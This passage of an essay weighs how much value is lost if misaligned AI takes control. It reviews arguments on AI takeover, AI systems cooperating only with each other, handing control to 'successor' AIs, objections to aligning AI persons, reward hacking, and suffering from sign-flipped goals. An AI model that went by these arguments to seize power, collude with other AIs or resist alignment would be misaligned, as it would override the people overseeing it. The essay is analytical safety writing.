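Carlsmith considers two reasons to be more hopeful when there are several agents. The first is that rivals might keep each agent from getting more than about 90% of what it wants, which would help if most of the damage comes from pursuing the last 10%. He can't think of a convincing example, and he points out that an agent's best outcome is always limited by its options, whether or not it has rivals. The second is that agents that have to live with one another might produce something better than any of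 them would alone. One reader of his essay suggested that this could happen because agents in a group reward each other for being considerate, and because a group is less likely than one mind to overlook something important.

That is plausible while the agents need each other. It is less reassuring for people if the AI systems need only each other, because they could then be considerate among themselves and ignore everyone else.

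Having more agents also makes it more likely that at least one shares your values. Carlsmith sets this aside because it changes the question, but it greatly affects the expected loss. Suppose each AI independently has a 1% chance of sharing your values, and an AI that doesn't share them produces nothing you care about. If one AI controls everything, your expected value is about 1% of the maximum on both the linear view and the bounded view used above. If 100 such AIs each control 1% of resources, your expected value is still 1% on the linear view. On the bounded view it rises to about 59%, because there is a 63% chance that at least one AI shares your values.

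This assumes that the systems' errors are independent. If all 100 have the same flaw, having 100 is no better than having one. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of more capable language models were more alike, which is some reason to expect shared flaws.

### What a minority could gain by trade

If some AI systems or people have good values, they may be able to achieve more than their share of resources suggests, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*. They suppose that a minority with at least about a millionth of all power wants to do whatever is best, and ask how much it could gain by trading with everyone else. For example, a multi-millionaire who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait might end up with most of them, despite owning only a tiny part of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them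 as much.

In their main example, one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If each group started with half of every galaxy, the first would trade distant galaxies it didn't care about for the other half of the Milky Way. The first group would then have the whole Milky Way, and the second would have every other galaxy, going from 50% of the resources to over 99.99%, so both would get nearly everything they wanted.

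Groups can also gain from trade if they want different kinds of star systems, have different attitudes to risk, or differ in how soon they want things. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two groups. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Working alone with half the resources, each group could achieve only 50% of its ideal, but a shared society might be 90% as good as the ideal by both groups' standards.

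A small minority might be able to get what it wants through only a slight change in what the majority does. Forethought gives the example of a majority that cares little about the welfare of digital beings. If treating those beings well takes few resources, a minority that does care could pay the majority to do it. A minority that controlled 1% of resources could improve far more lives this way than it could create good lives with that 1% alone.

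Trade helps much less when everyone's values are linear and nobody discounts the future. Every group then wants every galaxy, and the use one group considers best is probably very specific and nearly worthless to another. Compromises may fail even when the groups seem similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both value worship but worship different gods. Each might gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper, since no act of worship can honour both gods.

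On a linear view, a good outcome depends on how much people with the right values control before any trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the general population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, then so is about one in 100 of those who want resources without limit. Even if everyone outside that group gave up their claims to distant galaxies for almost nothing, altruists might end up with around 1% of the total, and some of them might be wrong about what is good.

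They conclude that, as long as nobody carries out threats to make the world worse, trade could lead to a mostly great future on every type of view they consider except the linear ones. Since many views are easy to satisfy, setting aside enough for each of them would take a very small share of resources.

Several conditions must hold for any of these gains to appear. The parties must be able to reach binding agreements, which superintelligent AI might make easier. The majority mustn't ban things that only the minority values. Power must be spread widely enough that someone with good values has some of it. Timing also matters, because people who would settle for a modest share today may become harder to satisfy once they are very rich and want more of something that never stops being valuable to them.

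Even a group that is easy to satisfy might demand a lot in return for giving up its claims. If it has as much power as the other group, it might insist on half the galaxies even though one would be enough for it.

The argument also applies when the parties are AIs. Suppose an AI with good values controls 1% of resources and flawed AI systems control the rest. If the flawed systems can get nearly everything they want from a few galaxies, the good AI might acquire most of the other galaxies. If the flawed systems all want to maximise paperclips, the good AI will probably keep only its 1%. And if one of them can take that 1%, Yudkowsky's objection to buying sunlight applies, because that system has no reason to trade for what it can seize.

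## The value of AI systems' own lives and projects

The calculations above count a galaxy as worthless if a good AI can't buy or keep it. That is right if a flawed AI fills the galaxy with paperclips, but it might instead fill it with other AI systems that enjoy their work, care about one another or get what they want. If such lives matter morally, the future could still be worth a lot even if people lose control of nearly everything.

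### Barnett's case that little is lost

Matthew Barnett defends this possibility in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). His main argument assumes total utilitarianism, which counts welfare equally whoever enjoys it. Hedonistic utilitarians count the welfare of conscious beings, and preference utilitarians count that of any being with preferences. Neither group gives a preference extra weight because a human holds it. An AI that runs the future will probably satisfy its own preferences whether or not people share them, so making those preferences match human ones doesn't obviously add any welfare.

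Barnett considers two ways alignment could still matter to a total utilitarian. Aligned AI systems might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create other conscious beings.

He finds little reason to believe the first. Conscious paperclip makers could take satisfaction in each new paperclip, just as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch, which is no worthier a goal. Many people think octopuses are conscious, though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both, it may arise readily in sophisticated minds. Most theories of consciousness are based on how a mind processes information, which doesn't require biology. Aligned and unaligned systems would also probably learn from much the same human data.

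Barnett thinks the second possibility is more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and people mostly create other conscious creatures to use them, for example as meat. Most people also want to leave wild places alone, even if data centres full of happy minds could be built there. An AI without that attachment to nature might create more welfare than an aligned one. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AI workers who supplied it were conscious would depend mainly on which design was cheapest, as it would under unaligned AI.

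Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, alignment could be good or bad and may be roughly neutral. This conclusion only compares the futures with and without alignment, and doesn't imply that either is close to the best feasible one. But by his own values, which give weight to people alive today, Barnett rates a future under unaligned AI well below one under aligned AI.

### Views centred on people alive today

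Alignment is much more clearly valuable if what matters is how existing people fare, because an AI that shared their preferences would try to keep them alive and make them better off. On this view, AI systems that don't exist yet count for little or nothing, however happy they would be.

On the same view, delay is also a serious harm, because people alive now will age and die while they wait. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, people could rationally accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction in return for the growth AI might bring. If the benefits of consumption approach a ceiling, they should be much more cautious. But large risks again become acceptable in the model if AI also greatly extends lives, because years of life gained can be compared directly with years lost.

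Barnett separately considers the view that the survival of the human species matters over and above the lives of individual people. On that view, no AI civilisation could make up for human extinction. He rejects the view as a form of discrimination between species. He also distinguishes extinction by AI from extinction by an asteroid, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation, whose future would not necessarily score 0.

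### When Christiano would hand over control

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano also considers whether unaligned AI could be morally valuable. He separates two properties that are easy to confuse. An AI might be a moral patient, meaning that people could wrong it by mistreating it. It might also have preferences that would make the universe better if satisfied. He thinks people should be kind to an AI with the first property, but that this is no reason to give it control of the universe. Christiano cares mostly about the second property when considering the long-run future, because the AI's preferences would determine what happens to all the other galaxies.

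He thinks people who would be glad for their "AI descendants", whatever those systems chose to do, are comparing AI to children. It would be just as accurate to compare AI to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some strange version of profit. That might have moral value, but not obviously. He also worries that developers will soon be able to make AI systems that seem so sympathetic that anyone who questioned whether they deserved the universe could look like a monster.

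Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. On the scale from 0 to 1, the successor's future must therefore be worth at least 90% as much as the future with aligned AI. If people with aligned AI would achieve 0.20, a good successor has to achieve at least 0.18, far more than the 0.05 in the earlier examples.

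He argues that at least some unaligned AI systems would qualify, partly because of the golden rule. He would be hesitant about Earth mistreating aliens from Alpha Centauri, and people's relationship with an unaligned AI might be similar.

1. People simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces intelligent life and a civilisation.
2. Shortly before that civilisation reaches humanity's present level of maturity, they show it the real world and hand over control.
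3. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain someone else's. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.
4. Selfish civilisations could accept a new world without giving up their own. So people first test whether the simulated civilisation would itself hand over control in the same circumstances, and they choose only one that would.

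If one civilisation in ten passed the test, finding a successor would take about ten times as much simulation. Christiano adds that people can't be sure they aren't inside such a test themselves, which gives even a selfish civilisation a reason to cooperate.

He admits that the idea is insane and that simulating evolution is a hopeless way to build AI. The example is some evidence that good successors are possible, but it is little evidence about the systems that developers actually train, which didn't evolve in a society of rivals and partners. He would also prefer aligned AI to a successor that was probably good, because aligned AI would let people think for longer and still hand over control later.

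Christiano guesses that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms could recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing at alignment. He says further thought could move this figure to 0% or above 90%. If the human-run future would be worth 0.20, and the unaligned future would have no other value, the unaligned future would be worth 0.05 by his guess.

One reader of his essay pointed out that a worthless AI could be worse than extinction. An AI that expanded everywhere would displace any valuable alien life that would otherwise have arisen or settled in the same region of space, whereas a nuclear war that ended humanity would not.

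### By-products and deliberate value

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Barnett that the amount of consciousness in the economy is mostly irrelevant. He expects nearly all future value to come from agents who are trying to create value. Minds that run factories have to be good at that work, and any happiness they feel is a side effect. Someone trying to create good lives could choose the kind of mind and the experiences for that purpose, and might get far more value from each unit of computation.

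An invented example shows how much this matters on a linear view. Suppose that in the human-run future, people with aligned AI devote 10% of resources to deliberately creating good lives. The rest of their resources, and all resources in the AI-run future, produce value only as a by-product, at a rate of 1 per unit. The table gives the value of the AI-run future as a percentage of the value of the human-run one.

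| Share of resources the AI devotes to good lives | Deliberate value is 1,000 per unit | Deliberate value is 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 91% |
| 1% | 11% | 92% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 199% | 109% |

If creating value deliberately is only twice as productive as creating it by accident, Barnett's near-equality holds almost regardless of the AI's goals. If it is 1,000 times as productive, whether AI workers are conscious hardly affects the comparison, which depends almost entirely on who tries to do good and how hard they try.

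The AI must also have the right idea of a good life. Greenblatt thinks two agents who both maximise good experiences could easily disagree so much about which experiences are best that one produces 100 times less value per unit of computation by the other's standards. In the example with a deliberate value of 1,000, an AI that devoted 10% of resources to experiences 100 times less valuable would produce about 2% of the value of the human-run future.

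Barnett objects that selfish happiness counts as much as altruistic happiness. A utilitarian should value an AI's extremely intense pleasure equally whether the AI produced it for itself or received it from another AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only altruists will design experiences carefully. Greenblatt answers that selfish beings have no particular reason to create many more beings. There are about 10¹⁰ people, a negligible fraction of the 10³⁸ minds in Bostrom's estimate, however much they pamper themselves.

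Barnett can argue that if aligned AI makes a small human population extremely rich, a total utilitarian might prefer an enormous population of unaligned AI systems with modest but good lives. Greenblatt considers both populations negligible compared with the computation that someone will spend on deliberately creating value. He also doubts that AI systems trained by present methods will care about their own experiences, and expects them to want particular outcomes in the world instead.

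Greenblatt's argument requires that some people want to do good on a very large scale and that enough of them have power. He notes that many of the richest people have set aside large fractions of their wealth for what they call altruism. But by Forethought's figures, billionaires give away only about 0.3% of their wealth a year. The argument about trade supports his view better. If most people compete for status by buying land on Earth or the prettiest stars, altruists could buy most of the computation cheaply, and the human-run future would be far better than one would expect from most people's motives.

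AI systems could make the same trades with each other, so Greenblatt also needs a reason to expect people to have better aims than AI systems.

### Whether people or AI would aim at better things

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a reason to favour people. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values built from familiar moral concepts, and humanity holds 1,000 of them in equal measure, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity then gives your values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI has values drawn at random from the million. If it holds S sets of values, the chance that yours is among them is S in a million, and its weight if present is 1/S. The expected weight is therefore 1 in a million whatever S is, which is a thousandth of the weight under aligned AI.

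Barnett replied that human generations also replace one another, and their values change. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so someone who fears new values should also fear their grandchildren's. Shah accepts that future generations might have values he would hate, but he expects to have much more in common with them than with an unaligned AI.

The result in Shah's example depends mostly on the assumption of a random draw. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing, and Barnett expects this to give them moral concepts close to people's, though he grants that an AI could learn the concepts without the preferences. If training made an unaligned AI 100 times as likely as chance to hold your values, the expected weight of those values would be 1 in 10,000, and aligned AI would be only 10 times better than unaligned AI.

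Barnett also argues that a wish to create good experiences is simple enough for many kinds of mind to reach, and that AI systems might have fewer of the intuitions that make people resist it. Shah suspects that utilitarianism in humans has a lot to do with empathy and the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and an AI may have neither. Barnett points out that explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, who on average may share others' emotions less readily. Shah is unconvinced that a pattern among humans, nearly all of whom have some empathy, is evidence about minds that might have none.

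Greenblatt instead claims that thoughtful people will tend to agree with him after long reflection, and that AI systems will agree much less. He expects training to leave AI systems with complicated and rather specific values. He gives little weight to how few people are utilitarians now, because human preferences may change more in the next 10 million years than in the last 2,000. But he doesn't defend the expected agreement in detail, and Carlsmith's complaint that nobody has shown that humans converge applies to him too.

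Whether reflective people would agree also affects the argument for keeping options open. Some readers told Barnett that a total utilitarian should support alignment even if AI systems might make better rulers, because people could still choose to hand over control later. Greenblatt notes that the option is worth having only if you expect whoever controls the future to use it reasonably. If Barnett is right that humans and unaligned AI would both use resources mostly for consumption, Greenblatt thinks both futures would waste a vast amount of value, and that it would be much better for people to agree on a carefully built successor with broadly reasonable moral views and give it most of the resources.

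### Consciousness and wellbeing

The by-product value of an AI-run future depends heavily on whether the AI systems are conscious. For a hedonist, a 20% chance that they are makes the expected value of their lives a fifth of what it would be if they were certain to be conscious. Shah thinks consciousness of pleasure and pain might solve a problem that only biological brains have, which is that the same brain has to act and learn at once. In present training methods, a separate procedure adjusts the AI after it acts, and the AI need not register the reward at all. He puts the chance that something like this explanation is right at perhaps 20%, but says the number is made up.

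People also disagree about what kind of thing the AI would be. Barnett imagines a civilisation with many members. One reader suggested that people who expect a worthless future imagine a single optimiser that could have joy, curiosity and friendship as goals, but whose thinking would not involve them. Octopuses may have evolved consciousness separately from humans, but this is only weak evidence against that picture, because consciousness might not belong to the part of a mind that makes plans.

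If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, unconscious AI systems could have good lives too. But one AI that ruled 20 billion galaxies might count as a single very satisfied being. Its future would contain enormous welfare only if satisfying one preference became more valuable with every extra galaxy of paperclips, or if the AI had divided itself into many beings with preferences of their own. And if wellbeing also requires knowledge and friendship, even a vast population of blissful paperclip makers might be badly off.

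Conscious workers could also feel fear and stress, so the by-products of a future containing them might have negative value. Greenblatt's point about deliberate effort doesn't remove that risk, since an AI indifferent to good experiences would have no reason to prevent bad ones.

### The treatment of aligned AI systems

Counting AI systems' interests can also lower the value of the human-run future. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity with unaligned systems and mistreating the systems themselves. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that if an AI is a person, with moral standing similar to a human's, people should generally not design it to be safe and aligned,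 because a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first, even at a cost to others.

Schwitzgebel thinks there is something wrong with a future in which trillions of AI systems serve a few billion people, even if every one of those systems is happy. Someone who counts only happiness could consider the same future very good. If accepting Schwitzgebel's view lowered the value of the human-run future from 0.20 to 0.12 and left the value of the flawed AI's future at 0.05, the loss from misalignment would fall from 0.15 to 0.07.

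That adjustment shrinks the loss only if the misaligned AI would treat other AI systems better than people would. An AI that took control would presumably want reliable subordinates too, and might design them to obey it with no concern for their interests. The argument against servile AI persons therefore applies to both futures.

### AI rulers compared with human rulers

Davidson compares AI takeover with takeover by a person or small group mostly by asking which ruler would have better aims by human standards. His argument that AI takeover may be less bad therefore doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

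Davidson compares how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers reward AI systems for appearing helpful and kind, and can monitor their actions, and even some of their thinking, far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He accepts that developers may accidentally reward very capable systems for deceiving them, but he expects an average future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

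Average values matter less than they seem to, because the comparison is between an AI that seizes power and a person who does. Davidson points out that people know much less about the values of future AI than about the range of human values. Suppose the goodness of an agent's values is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI. If agents seize power when their values fall below −1, about 16% of each group would seize power. The humans who did would average −1.5 and the AI systems −2.1, even though the average across all AI systems is higher than the average across all humans.

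But Davidson doubts that seizing power depends mainly on having bad long-term aims. Even an agent with excellent aims might take over if it didn't care about law, property or other people's freedom. An AI takeover would then be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good aims. In the example, if the tendency to seize power had nothing to do with aims, the AI systems that took over would still average 1.

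In the experiments on emergent misalignment and reward hacking, bad behaviour learned in one area often spread to others. This is evidence against separating failures of cooperation so cleanly from failures of values. If the two tend to occur together, a takeover is stronger evidence of an AI's aims than Davidson's argument allows.

Davidson thinks an AI, even one with alien values, is less likely to have the cruelty and vengefulness he fears in a human usurper. But he adds that ruthless people often harm others to get ahead, and a human ruler with complete power and limitless wealth would have less need to. He thinks an AI able to take over would be much less likely to make a disastrous mistake, for instance in responding to threats, but a human ruler could get the same benefit by following an AI's advice.

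Davidson's most serious doubt about his conclusion is about how future AI systems will be trained. Developers may increasingly train them on automated tasks, which reward them for making steady progress, using resources efficiently and doing nothing the task doesn't require. An AI that carried those drives into the long-run future might do something almost worthless with most of it. He still expects it to keep some concern for people from the rest of its training. He suggests training coding systems in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, so that they practise being considerate while they work.

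Readers of an earlier version of Davidson's note raised further objections. One thought his conclusion held only if alignment is easy, because the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values are if it does. Another said that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning often pursue goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. A third found that the arguments made human takeover look better in expectation, though with a lot of uncertainty.

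Another reader cited experiments with older language models. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and humans about 37%. In a separate study of repeated games, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once. The same reader noted that the models had no money at stake and nothing to spend it on. An AI that could take over the world would have much to gain, so behaviour in these games is a poor guide to how it would rule.

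## Flawed goals that produce suffering

An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might leave a universe with no one in it, which would score about 0. An AI that aimed to benefit minds but was slightly wrong about what is good for them might fill the universe with miserable ones, which would score far below 0. The value of the outcome could therefore fall before it rises as an AI's goals get closer to human values.

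In *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that an AI with slightly flawed goals could cause vast suffering. He calls an attempt at alignment that gets the goals almost right a "near miss". The resulting AI might create many beings similar to those people sympathise with, and Tomasik thinks it plausible that many near-miss AIs would cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximiser.

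People sometimes cause near misses themselves. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, so hunters trap birds to meet the demand, then wait to catch them again after their release. If nobody cared about the birds, this trade wouldn't exist. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he isn't sure this would hold for AI.

Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates suffering that agents cause as a side effect of large-scale goals from suffering they inflict on purpose, and an AI with flawed goals could cause either kind.

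### A reversed sign

Tomasik's simplest example is an AI that contains a perfect description of human values, V, and is meant to maximise it. A cosmic ray flips one sign, so the AI maximises −V. It then spreads through the galaxies and creates whatever people consider most evil. A more accurate description of human values makes the result worse. The AI would torment insects too if its designers had persuaded everyone that insects matter.

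A milder version of this error has happened. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion, quotes OpenAI's account of a bug that reversed the reward for a language model in training. Reversing the reward would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty on moving away from the starting model, and the output remained fluent. OpenAI had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only such text.

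Tomasik thinks people who want to reduce suffering have special reason to worry about an AI's goal being reversed. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that tried to reduce suffering could prevent at most that millionth, but with its goal reversed it would create nearly the maximum. On these numbers, giving an AI this goal does more expected harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above about one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He suspects it is quite valuable among people who can study these questions, but is less sure about writing it into an AI.

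In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 entry in the encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky recommends designing AI so that no simple error could make it pursue a fate worse than death. He considers adding a decoy to the AI's goal that ranks a sheet of paper with a certain code on it as the worst possible thing. An AI with a reversed goal would then cover the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But he expects the AI to notice that nobody would have a reason to make the sheets if its goal didn't mention them, and to delete that part of the goal.

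He prefers to give early AI systems limited tasks and no full description of human values. People who label examples for an AI could mark both death and fates worse than death as "bad", so that it never learns to tell them apart. A reader objected that such an AI wouldn't care which it caused if it had to choose. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. Language models already learn from human writing, which describes terrible things in detail, so it would be hard to keep this information from them.

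### Badly designed minds

In Tomasik's second example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be much less concentrated than under a reversed goal, because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

Caring about more kinds of beings could make this failure worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's rough estimate an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed to simulate one person. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human would consider a universe of miserable cows worse than one of equally miserable people.

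Which goal is safest depends on the kind of error. An AI that only wanted to prevent suffering wouldn't try to fill the universe with minds, so it would avoid creating badly designed ones that suffer. But if its goal were reversed, it would try to cause suffering, which would be disastrous. An AI that valued only happiness might well create badly designed minds, but it would be much safer if its goal were reversed, because it would then only minimise happiness.

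Tomasik doesn't show that a slightly wrong idea of happiness would produce misery instead of mild contentment. The kind of error in the sensor-hacking example is one way it could. An AI that judged happiness by what its creatures said would be satisfied with creatures that reported joy but felt despair. If it cared how they felt, it would have a reason to check and redesign them.

He also gives two reasons near-miss AI might cause less suffering than the alternatives. It might know enough about human values to avoid the worst agony, such as torture, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate torture if that helped with its calculations. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created far fewer conscious beings than a fully aligned AI would.

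### Suffering as a by-product

An AI could create minds that suffer even if it doesn't care about minds. Tomasik's earlier essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, describes an AI that takes over the world and builds many kinds of robot assistants. He expects AI systems at least as intelligent as people to have rich inner lives. They might experience work as effortful, because keeping track of effort helps an agent avoid wasting resources.

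Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so the most efficient way to build a capable worker might involve something like pain. Factory farming shows how suffering can happen without cruelty as a goal. People want cheap meat, and the cheapest way to produce it makes animals suffer. An AI might also run experiments on simulated minds because the results would be useful.

If digital workers can suffer, a universe run by a paperclip maximiser could be worse than one run by an AI that disliked suffering but had slightly wrong goals. In 2014, Tomasik left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering in expectation. People with obedient AI could also run digital workers that suffer. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with society's present values might make society's moral blind spots permanent.

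### Threats between agents with opposed values

Groups that share power can gain by trading, but also by threatening things that others care about. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

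MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if agents spend 1% of all resources carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, an otherwise perfect future falls in value from 1 to 0.98. It loses 0.01 because those resources no longer produce anything good, and another 0.01 because they produce something equally bad. If bad things count 100 times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

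Their optimism about trade assumed that nobody carries out threats. The prospects are worse if agents spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying them out.

| If the right moral view is | A mostly great future is |
|---|---|
| Bounded, with joint aggregation, and doesn't weigh bad things very heavily | Likely |
| Bounded, with joint aggregation, and weighs bad things heavily | Unlikely |
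| Bounded, with separate aggregation | Unlikely, and the future is probably worth zero or less |
| Linear, and doesn't weigh bad things heavily | Uncertain |
| Linear, and weighs bad things heavily | Unlikely |

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make threats. Laws against blackmail might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would easily agree on what counts as blackmail. For example, it isn't illegal for Bob to ask Alice for money because he will be sad otherwise, even if this distresses her.

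They say they haven't studied threats in any depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them. So even with the table, it is hard to estimate how much of the future's resources threats would consume.

Threatening to create suffering works only against someone who wants to prevent it. If every powerful AI were indifferent to suffering, none could gain by threatening the others with it. Adding one AI with good values could therefore introduce this danger, as well as opportunities for trade. An AI that controlled everything would have no rivals on Earth to threaten it, so sharing power among many AIs may be worse in this respect than one AI holding it all.

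### The effect on expected value

Suppose a flawed AI has a 90% chance of creating a future worth 0.3 and a 10% chance of creating one worth −1. The expected value is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.17.

Many estimates of the loss treat the bad future as worth 0, which would give 0.27 here. The true figure is lower, by an amount that depends on how heavily one weighs suffering. The table keeps the good future at 0.3 and changes only the value of the bad one.

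| Value of the bad future | Expected value with a 10% chance of it | Chance of it that would cancel the good future |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | 23% |
| −10 | −0.73 | 2.9% |
| −100 | −9.73 | 0.3% |
| −10,000 | −999.73 | 0.003% |

A flawed AI can also destroy more value than people with aligned AI would have achieved. If those people would have created a future worth 0.20 and the flawed AI created one worth −1, the loss would be 1.20.

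Anyone who gives suffering extra weight has to do so for human-run futures too. Suppose people use 0.1% of all resources in ways that create suffering as intense as the best lives are good. With no extra weight on suffering, this lowers the future's value by 0.001. If suffering counts 1,000 times as much, it lowers the value by 1, and a human-run future otherwise worth 0.20 is worth −0.80. An AI that left the universe empty would then be an improvement. Tomasik thinks humans are less likely than a near-miss AI to go wrong in the worst ways, because humans share basic instincts, but he notes that many people have believed that eternal torture is just. On a strictly negative utilitarian view, no future is better than an empty universe, so the scale can't be used because it needs a positive future to set at 1.

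### Objections about probability and correction

Yudkowsky himself expects fates worse than death to be rare, because most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that kills everyone, and only a few would make it seek something worse. In the forum discussion, a critic adds that a reversed sign would be disastrous only if everything else about the AI were nearly perfect, since an AI with a poor description of human values would use people as raw material. The critic also points out that the text from OpenAI's model was far from the worst possible.

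Another participant estimates that, for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, the chance of a reversed goal killing everyone before anybody notices is under one in a million. Reversing the reward usually stops such a system from learning at all. If it did learn to misbehave, people would notice and switch it off before it had the skills to deceive them. One worried reader lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing this.

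People who worry about this error reply that a future AI might learn faster than expected, its developers might be careless, or the error might appear only after deployment. The assumption that the AI starts out knowing nothing is also out of date, because language models learn a lot about the world before developers train them with rewards, as the model affected by OpenAI's bug had. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million figure accepts that a reversed sign is possible in a system that already knows a lot and takes a programmed goal literally, but seriously doubts that people will build AI that way.

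Even if the probability of a reversed goal is known, how much it matters depends on the moral view. A 1-in-30,000 chance of a reversed goal cancels out a human-run future worth 0.20 only if the resulting outcome is worth about −6,000. At one in a million, the outcome has to be worth about −200,000. If the worst use of resources is only as bad as the best use is good, the outcome is worth about −1, and the chance of a reversed goal hardly affects the expected value.

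The other routes are less extreme but harder to dismiss in this way. Developers can find a reversed sign by checking the code or the output. They have no such test for whether a new kind of digital mind is suffering, and an AI that carries out a threat may be working as its developers intended.

### Whether to do less alignment work

If near misses are worse than complete failures, research that brings AI closer to human values could make the future worse. Tomasik compares the risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere between. With no alignment research, developers might build a paperclip maximiser, with almost no risk of a near miss, and perfect research would remove the risk entirely. A little more research reduces the risk only if the world is already past the peak, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know whether it is. His curve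 leaves out every other source of suffering and all the good that aligned AI could do.

An invented example separates two kinds of alignment work. Suppose there is a chance c that an AI cares about minds and, if it does, a chance r that it has the right idea of a good life. Success is worth 0.20, caring with the wrong idea is worth −1, and not caring is worth 0. The expected value is

c × (0.20r − (1 − r)).

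Increasing r, the chance that the AI has the right idea of what to care about, always helps as long as there is some chance that it cares. Increasing c, the chance that it cares, helps only if r is above 83%. If caring with the wrong idea were worth −0.1 instead, that threshold would fall to 33%. The argument is therefore a reason to be careful about making AI care before it understands what it should care about, but not a reason to stop improving that understanding.

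Tomasik likewise thinks that people worried about near misses can probably do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research in general. According to the Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016), there is reason for optimism about such work because avoiding a set of terrible outcomes is easier than hitting one very specific good one. People with many different values could also support this work.

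Preventing a reversed sign might take little work. One forum participant thinks an extra hour reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. The sceptic who gave the one-in-a-million estimate replies that warning developers about sign errors would do more harm than good, even if the chance of disaster were 1 in 30,000, because it would mainly convince them that people who worry about AI risk are crazy.

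## Whether flawed goals last or are corrected

A flaw that developers fix within a week destroys almost none of the future's value, however bad that week is. Most estimates of the loss so far assume that an AI keeps its flawed goals permanently.

### A thousand years or a billion

Suppose a flaw in an AI's goals halves the value of everything that happens while the AI has it. If civilisation lasts a billion years and never corrects the flaw, it loses half its value. If it corrects the flaw after 1,000 years, it loses half of one millionth of its value, or 0.00005%. By Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ lives per century, the temporary flaw still loses the equivalent of 5 × 10³⁸ lives, but the loss from the permanent one is a million times larger.

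The temporary flaw is nearly harmless only if the AI allocates no resources irreversibly before people correct it. Let L be the fraction of value that the flaw destroys, t the time until correction, T the length of the future, and a the share of resources that the AI has committed for good by then. The total loss is

L × (a + (1 − a) × t/T).

The table uses L = 0.5 and T = 1 billion years.

| Share of resources committed for good | Loss if corrected after 1,000 years | Loss if corrected after 1 million years |
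|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00005% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.05% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Once the AI has committed even 1% of resources, it hardly matters whether the correction takes a thousand years or a million.

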